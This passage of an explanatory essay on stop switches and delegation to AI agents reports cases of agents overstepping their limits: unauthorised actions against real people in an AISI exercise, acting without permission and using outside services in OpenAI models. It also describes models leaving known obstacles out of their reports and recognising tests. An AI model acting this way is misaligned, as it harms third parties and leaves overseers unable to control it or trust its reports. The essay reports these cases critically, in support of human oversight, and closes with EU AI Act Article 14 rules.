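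Earlier in 2026, AISI ran a security exercise 122 times with live internet access, and in 10 of those runs AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions were partly to blame because, as OpenAI points out, nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, which it could not have done if it had given up the power to stop the agents.

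OpenAI's own tests of Astra were more favourable. The company's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful or unauthorised actions in web browsing and office work, such as making transactions without permission. OpenAI also built a test around the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In that test, Sol exceeded its authority in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*.

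Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's tests and worse in AISI's. A developer may be able to correct a known failure without preventing a different one. A note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

OpenAI then cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks but did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authority or for telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used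 outside services when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to train a model to push through obstacles and still respect its limits.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. OpenAI had also resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

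A principal who receives incomplete reports is more likely to make mistakes, which reduces the value of his switch. If incomplete reports raised the warehouse manager's chance of error from 0.1 to 0.3, the switch would be worth 1.8 instead of 4.6. The manager would still have a reason to keep it, but a stronger reason to insist on accurate reports.

Version changes create another difficulty for irrevocable delegation. A principal who commits permanently to one version keeps its faults, including those that nobody has found yet. If the developer can replace that version with a better one, it can also replace it with one that does nothing, so the developer still has the power to stop the system and only the principal has given it up.

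### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require a way to stop some AI systems. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit assessment, education and medical devices. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". These requirements apply only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate to the system.

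Reaching a safe state may take some planning. If an AI system controls a lift, stopping it should not leave passengers between floors. A medical device may have to finish what it is doing or hand over to a doctor before it stops.

The requirement does not apply yet. The EU postponed it in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

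| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used in listed areas | Recruitment, credit assessment, education, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are, or help make safe, products covered by listed EU laws | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is compatible with a power given as security. If a bank uses an AI system to assess whether people can repay their loans, someone working for the bank must be able to stop the system, but the article gives a borrower no right to withdraw the bank's security. The article forbids high-risk systems that nobody can stop, but it allows people to make commitments that they cannot revoke themselves. An AI agent that only sells pledged shares after a default would probably not count as high-risk, because it does not decide who is creditworthy.

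According to Legal 500, the transitional rules apply the Act to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though stricter rules apply to systems intended for public authorities. A business could therefore release a system in November 2027 that nobody can alter or stop, and article 14 might never apply to it because its design would never change.
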